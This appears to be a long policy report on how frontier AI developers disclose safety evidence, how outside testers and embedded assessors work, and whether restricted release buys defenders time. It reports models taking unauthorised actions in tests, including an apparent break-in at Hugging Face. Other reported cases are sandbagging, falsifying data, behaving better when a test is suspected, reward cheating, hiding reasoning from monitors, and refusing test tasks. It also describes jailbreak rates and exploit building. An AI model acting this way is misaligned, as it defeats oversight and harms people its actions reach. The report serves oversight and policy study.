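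FINRA can force a firm out of the brokerage business because federal law requires most brokers to join, and a federal agency supervises FINRA itself. Without a similar law, an AI standards body could criticise or expel a member but could not stop a release, and it would have no power over a company that never joined. Meta might stay out, since its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the idea of such a body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

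## What developers disclose and who checks it

Regulators, courts and standards bodies need evidence about a model to judge its release, and most of the public evidence comes from the company that sells it. Developers publish a system card or a similar report at launch. Outside organisations test some models before release, but they need the developer's permission and often its help. In September 2026 frontier developers promised to give outsiders much deeper access. OpenAI began doing so in November, on narrower terms than it had promised.

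### What the launch documents contain

The table compares what Anthropic published alongside Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November with what OpenAI published alongside GPT-6 Astra in September. Google's column combines Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers an older model, with an outside test of Gemini 4 Argon in October.

| | Anthropic: Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Google: Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon |
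|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Biology, cybersecurity, automated AI research | Biology, cybersecurity | Weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, manipulation, AI research |
| Safeguard tests | Harmful requests, hidden malicious instructions | Jailbreaks, harmful requests, hidden malicious instructions | Google's judgement that its protections substantially reduce cyber risk |
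| Alignment tests | Automated audit, sandbox escapes, honesty, readouts of internal calculations | Staying within the task, 54,000 simulated coding tasks, how easily monitors catch the model | Exploratory tests of stealth and situational awareness |
| Outside testers | METR, UK AI Security Institute | Apollo Research, Irregular, UK AI Security Institute | Unnamed groups for Gemini 3 Pro; Apollo Research for Gemini 4 Argon |
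| Admitted weaknesses | Suspects tests more often; poor judgement of what is new in science | Reasoning harder to monitor; can underperform on purpose without detection | Gemini 3 Pro set off an early warning in cybersecurity |
| Unreleased models | Covered in a separate Risk Report | New security rules for internal use | The 2025 report is about one released model |

Anthropic's card is very detailed, but the detail doesn't always show how close a model is to a limit. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult biology projects. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed.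 But no team's report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model has not reached the company's higher biology threshold, but he asks what result would have shown that it had. Readers can see that the numbers have risen since the last model, but not how much further they would have to rise before Anthropic acted.

Google's report is clearer on this point, since it lists each threshold and whether the model reached it. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cyber challenges in an older set but completed none of 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had triggered an early warning but had not reached the critical level. However, the report identifies its outside testers only as "third party evaluator(s)", so readers cannot ask them how long they had or what they were unable to try. They also tested an earlier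 version of the model, which Google considered similar enough to the final one.

System cards usually describe products, but some risk comes from models a company uses only internally, like the research model in the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) addresses this risk better than a system card can, because it assesses a model identified only as "Model 2" alongside Mythos 5 and includes notes on its coverage of unreleased models.

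### Scores that look comparable

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2, it published a table comparing the model's benchmark results with competitors'. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%. Anthropic notes in a footnote that each lab's scores on this test "are based on unique tasks", so these scores alone don't show a security team choosing between the models that Anthropic's is much better.

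Two identical models can score this far apart if they are tested on different tasks. A hypothetical model that solves 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones would score 76% on one company's set if 80% of the tasks were easy, but 62% on another company's set if only 60% were. Mythos 5.2 may be the stronger model, but the table can't show whether it is.

Comparing Anthropic's own models is more useful, assuming the company gave them all the same tasks. The new version scored 14.6 points higher than Mythos 5.1, which scored 61.7%. Opus 5.5 scored 67.6%, but that was "without safeguards", so an ordinary Opus customer would probably see a lower figure.

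The score is also hard to interpret as safety evidence, because a model that scores higher is more useful both to vetted defenders and to people who would misuse it. Tests of unauthorised behaviour are easier to interpret, but each developer designs its own. Anthropic's weakened sandbox and OpenAI's honeypot both measure whether a model goes beyond its task, but they are different tests, so failure rates of 3.1% in one and 0% in the other don't show which company's model is more trustworthy.

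### Government testers

The main civilian tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It gets access to models through agreements with developers, including commitments Anthropic made in June. The voluntary federal review also gives officials early access, but its cyber tests are secret.

The public therefore learns little from this testing. During the dispute over Fable 5, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after Anthropic improved them. Anthropic says they agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong", but its summary of their opinion gives no figures. The reported opinion is still notable because CAISI's parent department had imposed the export controls over a report that someone had bypassed the original safeguards.

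The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes more under its own name. It too relies on cooperation, and it writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to impose requirements on developers. It has still published findings that embarrassed both a developer and itself, including an August report on unauthorised actions that Mythos 5 took during AISI's cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts such actions in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. Anthropic published this analysis in October at the same time as an independent report from AISI, so readers could compare the two.

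Testing dangerous abilities is dangerous, and an accident can reduce how much testing gets done. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most work resumed around 1 October, after AISI restricted internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reassessed its test design. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and OpenAI released Astra during the two-month pause.

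### What private testers found

Developers also invite private organisations to test models before release. OpenAI has done this since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The testers' independence varies with how much time, access and control over the text they have.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, examined Mythos 5.2 without payment. It worked mainly through the kind of interface customers use, plus a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. METR (2026) found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with verifiable results. It was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research, but thought this unlikely. METR drafted the summary for the system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR's observations date from 23 September, 47 days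 before the launch.

Four days before that launch, METR published a separate assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, based on much more internal information. Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate as a speedup of about 1.9 times, possibly up to 3, and uses it to dispute Anthropic's decision that the model had not reached the company's threshold for automated research. He may be wrong about the threshold, but without METR's estimate he would have had only Anthropic's own evidence.

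Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, publishes its results for several developers on one page. It had three days to test a near-final version of Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo declined to treat this and other low rates as substantial evidence, partly because Astra so often mentioned being tested.

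Apollo had a similar difficulty with Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October. The model misbehaved much less than earlier models but mentioned being tested much more often. When asked whether it was being evaluated, it wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". It also scored close to the maximum on Apollo's tests of the ability to sabotage AI research, so those tests could no longer measure the limit of its abilities. In May, Meta's Muse Spark had shown the highest rate of test awareness Apollo had recorded up to then. In February, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

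### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The highest published figure is the 96% for a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The other recent figures measure different things:

| Tester and model | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, pre-release Mythos 5.2 | The model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% of cases |
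| Apollo Research, GPT-6 Astra | The model stated that it might be in a test | 41–51% of samples |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 | Internal readouts linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice | 43% of audit transcripts |

Anthropic's figure is lower than AISI's, but it may be more worrying because Anthropic looks for cases where a model's suspicion that it was being tested affected what it did. A model can also suspect a test and behave normally. To find these cases, Anthropic uses tools that examine the model's internal calculations and a second model that scores the evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the figure as 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't correct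 the other test results for it.

An outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes giving models a task that tempts them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence had little effect on Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

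A hypothetical example shows how this could distort a test. Suppose a model cheats 7% of the time when it suspects a test and 34% of the time when it does not, and it suspects a test in 96% of the evaluator's runs. The evaluator would measure a cheating rate of about 8%. If the model never suspected a test in ordinary work, it would cheat 34% of the time there, more than four times the measured rate. The true distortion is probably smaller, because a passing suspicion is weaker than an explicit statement in the prompt. peralice ran the experiment in a couple of days on a single task and calls the results very tentative.

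This problem weakens some tests much more than others. If a model writes a working attack on a browser, that is good evidence of a dangerous ability whether or not the model suspected a test. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because it may have held back. Apollo found in September 2025 that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes underperformed strategically. The problem weakens evidence of good behaviour most, because a model would behave well if it believed someone was watching. This undermines OpenAI's justification for releasing Astra, which rested partly on the model's good behaviour in tests.

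Evaluators could make tests more realistic or study records of ordinary work, where a model is less likely to infer that it is being tested. Both approaches require more access than an outside tester normally gets in three days.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a related argument. Testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. A tester has to be inside the company to see these.

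Anthropic pledged in September to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access". On 22 September OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors, and on 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control in training, tests or internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff |
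| Goodfire | Models' internal calculations, to find and fix problems in training runs | Researchers working within OpenAI with Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own checks may have missed | Versions of the model, records of training and tests, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, with their full reasoning, and selected internal tests |

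This is much more access than a three-day test allows, but less than an employee has. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, which could discourage employees from reporting problems.

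OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen. This explanation is plausible for a first attempt. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

The assessors have more freedom over their conclusions than over the evidence they can publish. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo's terms are similar, and OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition that Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.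 Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This leaves a large gap in public disclosure, because system cards usually omit these models too. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings and could act on them, but customers and the public won't see them.

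*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's September principles gives a developer time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. The November protocol also includes disclosure periods. A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could use, but less so for a finding about a company's procedures, because publicity may be what gets the company to change them.

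The assessors also differ in their financial independence. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace, but OpenAI approves the individual staff members. Goodfire is less clearly independent. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion before Goodfire declined. He thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. Goodfire's help may still make OpenAI's models safer, but a buyer should give more weight to the reports from Apollo, METR and Transluce.

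All four also depend on OpenAI for future access, which gives them a reason to be tactful. Their right to describe the restrictions they worked under partly offsets this. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which gives the company a reason not to refuse.

### What the law requires

Embedded assessments are voluntary, but the law requires some disclosures. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require them to use any. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

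New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It requires them to publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state has already opened registration for these developers.

Illinois goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first for any state. The law, SB 315, was signed in July 2026 and also takes effect at the start of 2027. Bills before Congress could override some of these state laws before the first audit takes place.

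The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Those that follow the EU's code of practice send the Commission a detailed report on each model, which the public mostly does not see. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum is $300 million, a much stronger deterrent than a state fine of $1 million.

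A developer can meet several of these duties with one set of procedures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit both California's law and the EU code. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI also keeps its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices beyond what the law requires.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", which leaves each company free to decide when that is. There are no penalties for breaking these promises. The Next Web reported that the agreement also sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.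 The shared alerts could be useful if signatories send them promptly, because a weakness in one company's test environment may exist in another's.

### Whether a buyer can check

Developers expect safety evidence to influence customers. On the day OpenAI named its assessors, Altman said that an outside opinion on safety work would become "increasingly important and valuable". Anthropic and OpenAI have also matched each other's promises on outside access within days, much as they did on data retention.

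A buyer can verify only part of this evidence. It can run its own work through Fable and Astra to count how often each blocks a harmless request, and hire testers to try known jailbreaks. It can also compare results from organisations such as FAR.AI and Gray Swan, which put the same questions to several models. For buyers of Grok 4.5, made by xAI (now SpaceX's AI business), FAR.AI's estimate of how cheaply an attacker could jailbreak the model is more useful than any figure from a developer's own test.

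A buyer can't verify how a model behaved in training, what the developer's unreleased models have done or whether internal staff ignored an alarm. OpenAI's staff dismissed an alarm before the Hugging Face break-in, and customers learned of it only because OpenAI investigated and published the result. Buyers have to rely on the assessors to check these things, but Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

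Financial audits are more useful to buyers than AI assessments because auditors apply the same rules to every company and a regulator can punish false statements. AI assessments have only the beginnings of such rules. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so readers could compare its access with that of other assessors who use the standard. The Illinois audits could go further from 2028 if auditors examine the same things at each developer and publish enough for customers to compare developers.

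## What early access has achieved and how long the advantage lasts

Developers justify restricted release mainly by the head start it gives defenders, which Google calls a "vital adaptation window". But a fix protects people only after they install it, so the usable head start is shorter than the window itself:

usable head start = time until attackers can get an equal capability − time needed to find, report, repair and install the fix

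If defenders get the capability on day 0 and attackers get it on day 120, a fix that takes 45 days protects users 75 days before attackers catch up. A fix that takes 200 days leaves attackers 80 days to use the flaw.

### Two examples from Firefox

Anthropic reported on 22 May, 45 days after announcing Mythos Preview, that Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model. The first open-weight model that might equal Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in August, at least 116 days after the announcement. The head start for these flaws was therefore at least 71 days, minus the time users took to install the update.

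Attackers could have had a head start over users on a Firefox flaw that Mozilla fixed in October, because Mozilla publishes security fixes in the browser's source code before it ships them. The interval is known as the patch gap. Ament, Edelman and Barry's team at the research organisation Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla labels these fixes as ordinary improvements, but the model identified which ones concerned security and chose the flaws to attack without further help. It built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The exploit cost about $1,000 in computing and worked on all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October.

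Each attack also needed an unpublished flaw to escape the isolated process in which Firefox runs web pages. According to the Russian news report *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), Mozilla fixed this flaw on 27 October, after Epoch had reported it.

| | Flaws fixed in Firefox 150 | Unpublished flaw fixed in Firefox 159 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the count | 7 April, Mythos Preview announced | 17 September, start of the period Epoch tested |
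| Time until attackers could get the capability | At least 116 days | 0 days, since GLM-5.3 was already public |
| Time until Mozilla had a fix | At most 45 days | 40 days |
| Usable head start, before delays in installing | At least 71 days | −40 days |

If the October flaw was already in Firefox in the spring, Mozilla missed it while working with Mythos Preview. The same Russian report says that a similar attack on Chrome failed even though Epoch spent about $100,000 on it, so browsers differ a good deal in how exposed they are.

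### Flaws found and flaws repaired

By 22 May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, of which it rated 400 high or critical. Anthropic withheld most details to protect users who did not yet have a fix, so outsiders cannot check the total or tell how many flaws the partners have repaired.

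More information is available about open-source software, which Anthropic scans separately. Anthropic (2026) tracks those flaws on a public dashboard, and Openwall (2026) preserved some of its figures from May:

| Flaws of all severities in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
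| Patched as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Many of the reports are recent, and maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But the 1,596 reports that Anthropic had sent by 22 May were over five months old by November. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws in those reports, only 39% of the flaws would have been fixed. This is a rough upper limit, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without announcing them. It also lowered its November totals after finding many duplicates, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

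Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 94% as real. The 94% includes flaws that maintainers already knew about or don't intend to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without this review.

The models also seem to overrate severity. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that, among flaws in Anthropic's ledger rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. The partners' total of 10,000 may be too high for the same reason, if they relied on the model's ratings. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also found that the ledger listed 202 fixed flaws when the dashboard showed 421.

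Maintainers are struggling with the volume of flaw reports. Many are volunteers who were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written reports. Several told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Companies that repair their own code can move faster. Customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, using a model that was already on general sale. Waiting also wastes work, as with a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that, according to VulnCheck, the startup AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

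OpenAI and Google do not seem to publish a comparable running count. Google's September announcement gives the number of partners in its programme but not the number of flaws they found.

### How quickly other models caught up

The most useful common test is "The Last Ones", a simulated company network built by Britain's AISI. A full attack takes 32 steps and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. The figures below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026):

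| Model | Month in 2026 | Weights | Average steps | Full attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Closed | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first test | April | Closed | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | April | Closed | Not given | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | Closed | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | June | Open | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | July | Open | 17 | 1 of 10 |

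OpenAI came close to Anthropic within weeks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. AISI had earlier reported 73% for Mythos Preview at that level, so a gap of a few points doesn't establish which model was better. Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale in June.

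These closed models came with safeguards that attackers cannot simply remove, so the most important date is when an open-weight model catches up. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was still clearly behind that month. On ExploitBench, it never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious result, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of 41 flaws.

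It is debatable which open-weight model first equalled Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic and dated 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) said that models of similar capability "have now arrived". Using simple techniques, they got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, but the US government's testers at CAISI also rated it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. It was released in August, so those models date from January or February, slightly before Mythos Preview.

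The evidence is stronger for Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot released it in October and published the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports results from three new simulated networks with better defences. On one of them, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). That difference is too small to show that K3.1 Pro is better. Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network. These scores can't be compared with those from The Last Ones, which had no active defences.

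AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test, while K3.1 Pro ran as released and refused nothing. A successful run cost about $42 (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*).

Attackers had to wait between four and eight months after the announcement of Mythos Preview for an open-weight equivalent, depending on whether GLM-5.3 or K3.1 Pro counts as one. Anthropic had predicted on 2 June that an equivalent would appear in six to twelve months, but GLM-5.3 arrived less than three months after that date and the weights of K3.1 Pro less than six. AISI thinks the gap between open and closed models has broadly held since July. If it stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra was in September would appear between January and April 2027.

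### Finding a flaw and building an attack

Some critics think Anthropic had little to restrict, because weaker models could already find many of the same flaws. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, on Schneier on Security, that it is "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. AISLE reports that even some small open models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. But recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

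Mythos Preview also found very little in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Only one of its five reports described a real security flaw, and that flaw was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model was better than the AI tools he had used before. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find.

Google's tests on Chrome's V8 component also suggest that different models find many of the same issues. Popa and Flynn report that Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber found 55 confirmed issues, the ordinary 3.5 Flash found 47, and Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. At least one of the other two models found 45 of Flash Cyber's 55. Google ran this test on its own product and gave each model the same number of runs, though the cost may have differed. The counts don't show how serious the issues were. Google didn't include Mythos Preview,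 and it left newer Claude models out of a related Chrome test because they refused the tasks.

An attacker needs a working exploit as well as a flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, and estimates that Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a range of three to thirteen months. Its advantage in finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but Project Glasswing's credits had also paid for more searching, and earlier models might have found many of these flaws with the same budget.

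This reply is convincing about attackers, and the Firefox experiment supports it. A published fix already shows where a flaw is, so the remaining hard part is building the attack. The reply also means that many defenders did not have to wait for Mythos Preview to start searching their code. Access would still have helped them, because a model that can build an exploit can prove that a flaw is real, which leaves fewer false alarms for people to check.

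### Whether restriction bought time

Attackers use AI agents, but there is little public evidence that they have used models of this strength. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber defence, cites a 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic said AI had carried out almost entirely. It also cites reports that suspected Chinese government hackers used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country in August 2026. The 2025 campaign came before Mythos Preview, and Booz Allen doesn't identify the model used in August.

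Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He saw little sign of unusual harm even though GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month. "Black October" followed, with a run of critical flaws disclosed in popular software such as GitLab. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument, though nervously, and concedes that "fine" may understate the disruption.

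The calm after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence about what would have happened in April. By August, defenders had already spent four months repairing software, so their head start could partly explain the calm. The October disclosures don't settle the question either, because disclosing a flaw doesn't show that anyone used it in an attack.

Restricting access probably gave useful time to organisations like Mozilla, which control their own code and can send updates quickly. It did much less for volunteer projects, which had patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic reported, and for organisations that are slow to install updates. Open-weight models may help some of these groups. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the break-in by OpenAI's models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's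 *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, cannot change its tactics in a week.

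## Can powerful systems be released while control is kept?

Developers want to control who uses a model, who holds copies of its weights, and what the model itself does. They limit use through vetting, classifiers and account rules, and prevent copying by keeping the weights on secure machines. Training and misalignment monitoring are meant to keep the model within its instructions.

A developer can lose one kind of control and keep the others. The forum members who reached Mythos Preview used it without permission, but nothing suggests they had its weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models went far beyond their task, although no outsider was directing them and nobody had copied them. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over copies and can't later regain control over use.

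Releasing a hosted model to the public mainly makes its use harder to control, because many more people can try to misuse it. Release doesn't move the weights, although competitors can train their own models on the model's answers. The developer needs to control the model's behaviour even before release, because its staff already use the model for work.

People who disagree about release often have different kinds of control in mind. The table lists five positions and separates their factual claims from their judgements about acceptable risk.

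| Position | Factual premises | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Layered safeguards are enough for release | Safeguards stop nearly all serious misuse; the model rarely exceeds its instructions; tests would show if either were false | The remaining risk is worth the benefits |
| The strongest models should stay inside, or nobody should train them | Nobody can yet control these models reliably | Losing the benefits is better than taking the risk |
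| Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe | A model can do serious harm inside its developer; secrecy hides problems | A model too risky for the public is too risky for building its successor |
| Companies can sell results and keep the model | Customers can benefit without direct access; the company can check what it sells | A few companies may hold such models alone |
| Restriction is partly marketing and concentrates power | Developers profit from restriction; the danger is smaller than they claim | Concentrated private power is worse than some extra misuse |

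### Releasing a model behind layers of safeguards

OpenAI argued on 1 September that Astra could cause severe cyber harm if a malicious user directed it or if it acted without authorisation. The company had protections against both and concluded that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Anthropic's case for Fable relies even more on the protections around the model, because Fable has the same underlying abilities as Mythos.

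The evidence on misuse is fairly good. Both companies' models have resisted jailbreaks better than some competitors', and there is little public evidence of severe attacks using them. The evidence on behaviour has also improved. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra never tried to get around an automated reviewer's refusal to allow an action.

The weakest premise is that tests would reveal a failure. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and OpenAI has admitted that it would probably not notice if Astra deliberately underperformed. OpenAI also says that monitoring "cannot replace good alignment" as models become more capable. Even if the argument works for Astra, it may not work for a much stronger model.

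Better tests would still not determine how much risk is acceptable. Suppose, to use invented figures, that safeguards cut the yearly chance of a model helping to cause a disaster that kills 5,000 people from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The average toll would fall from 50 deaths a year to five. Some people might accept the remaining risk in exchange for faster medical research, while others might refuse because the people at risk never agreed to it, or because they think 5,000 deaths at once are worse than the same number spread over many years. OpenAI makes a judgement of this kind when it uses the word "sufficiently", and it has not given a figure for the risk it would accept.

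### Keeping the strongest models inside

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios about employees' fears over unreleased models. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. The sources said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some people wanted to reserve future models for internal use, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

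Mills describes two technical problems. In reinforcement learning, more capable models get better at earning rewards by cheating, which can include bypassing safeguards. The most advanced models also show less of their reasoning. Sources said some had hidden it entirely or written a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them.

The sources were anonymous, and their number doesn't show what share of employees agree with them. OpenAI did not find Astra hiding complex reasoning inside unrelated text, but the sources were describing more advanced internal models, so both accounts could be right. The evidence that the unreleased models are very capable is stronger. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

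Keeping a model inside the company would help most if the main danger came from outside users, such as criminals looking for a jailbreak. But both technical problems concern the model's own behaviour, which can cause harm wherever the model runs. If the employees are right about those problems, they have a better argument for not training the next model than for keeping it in-house.

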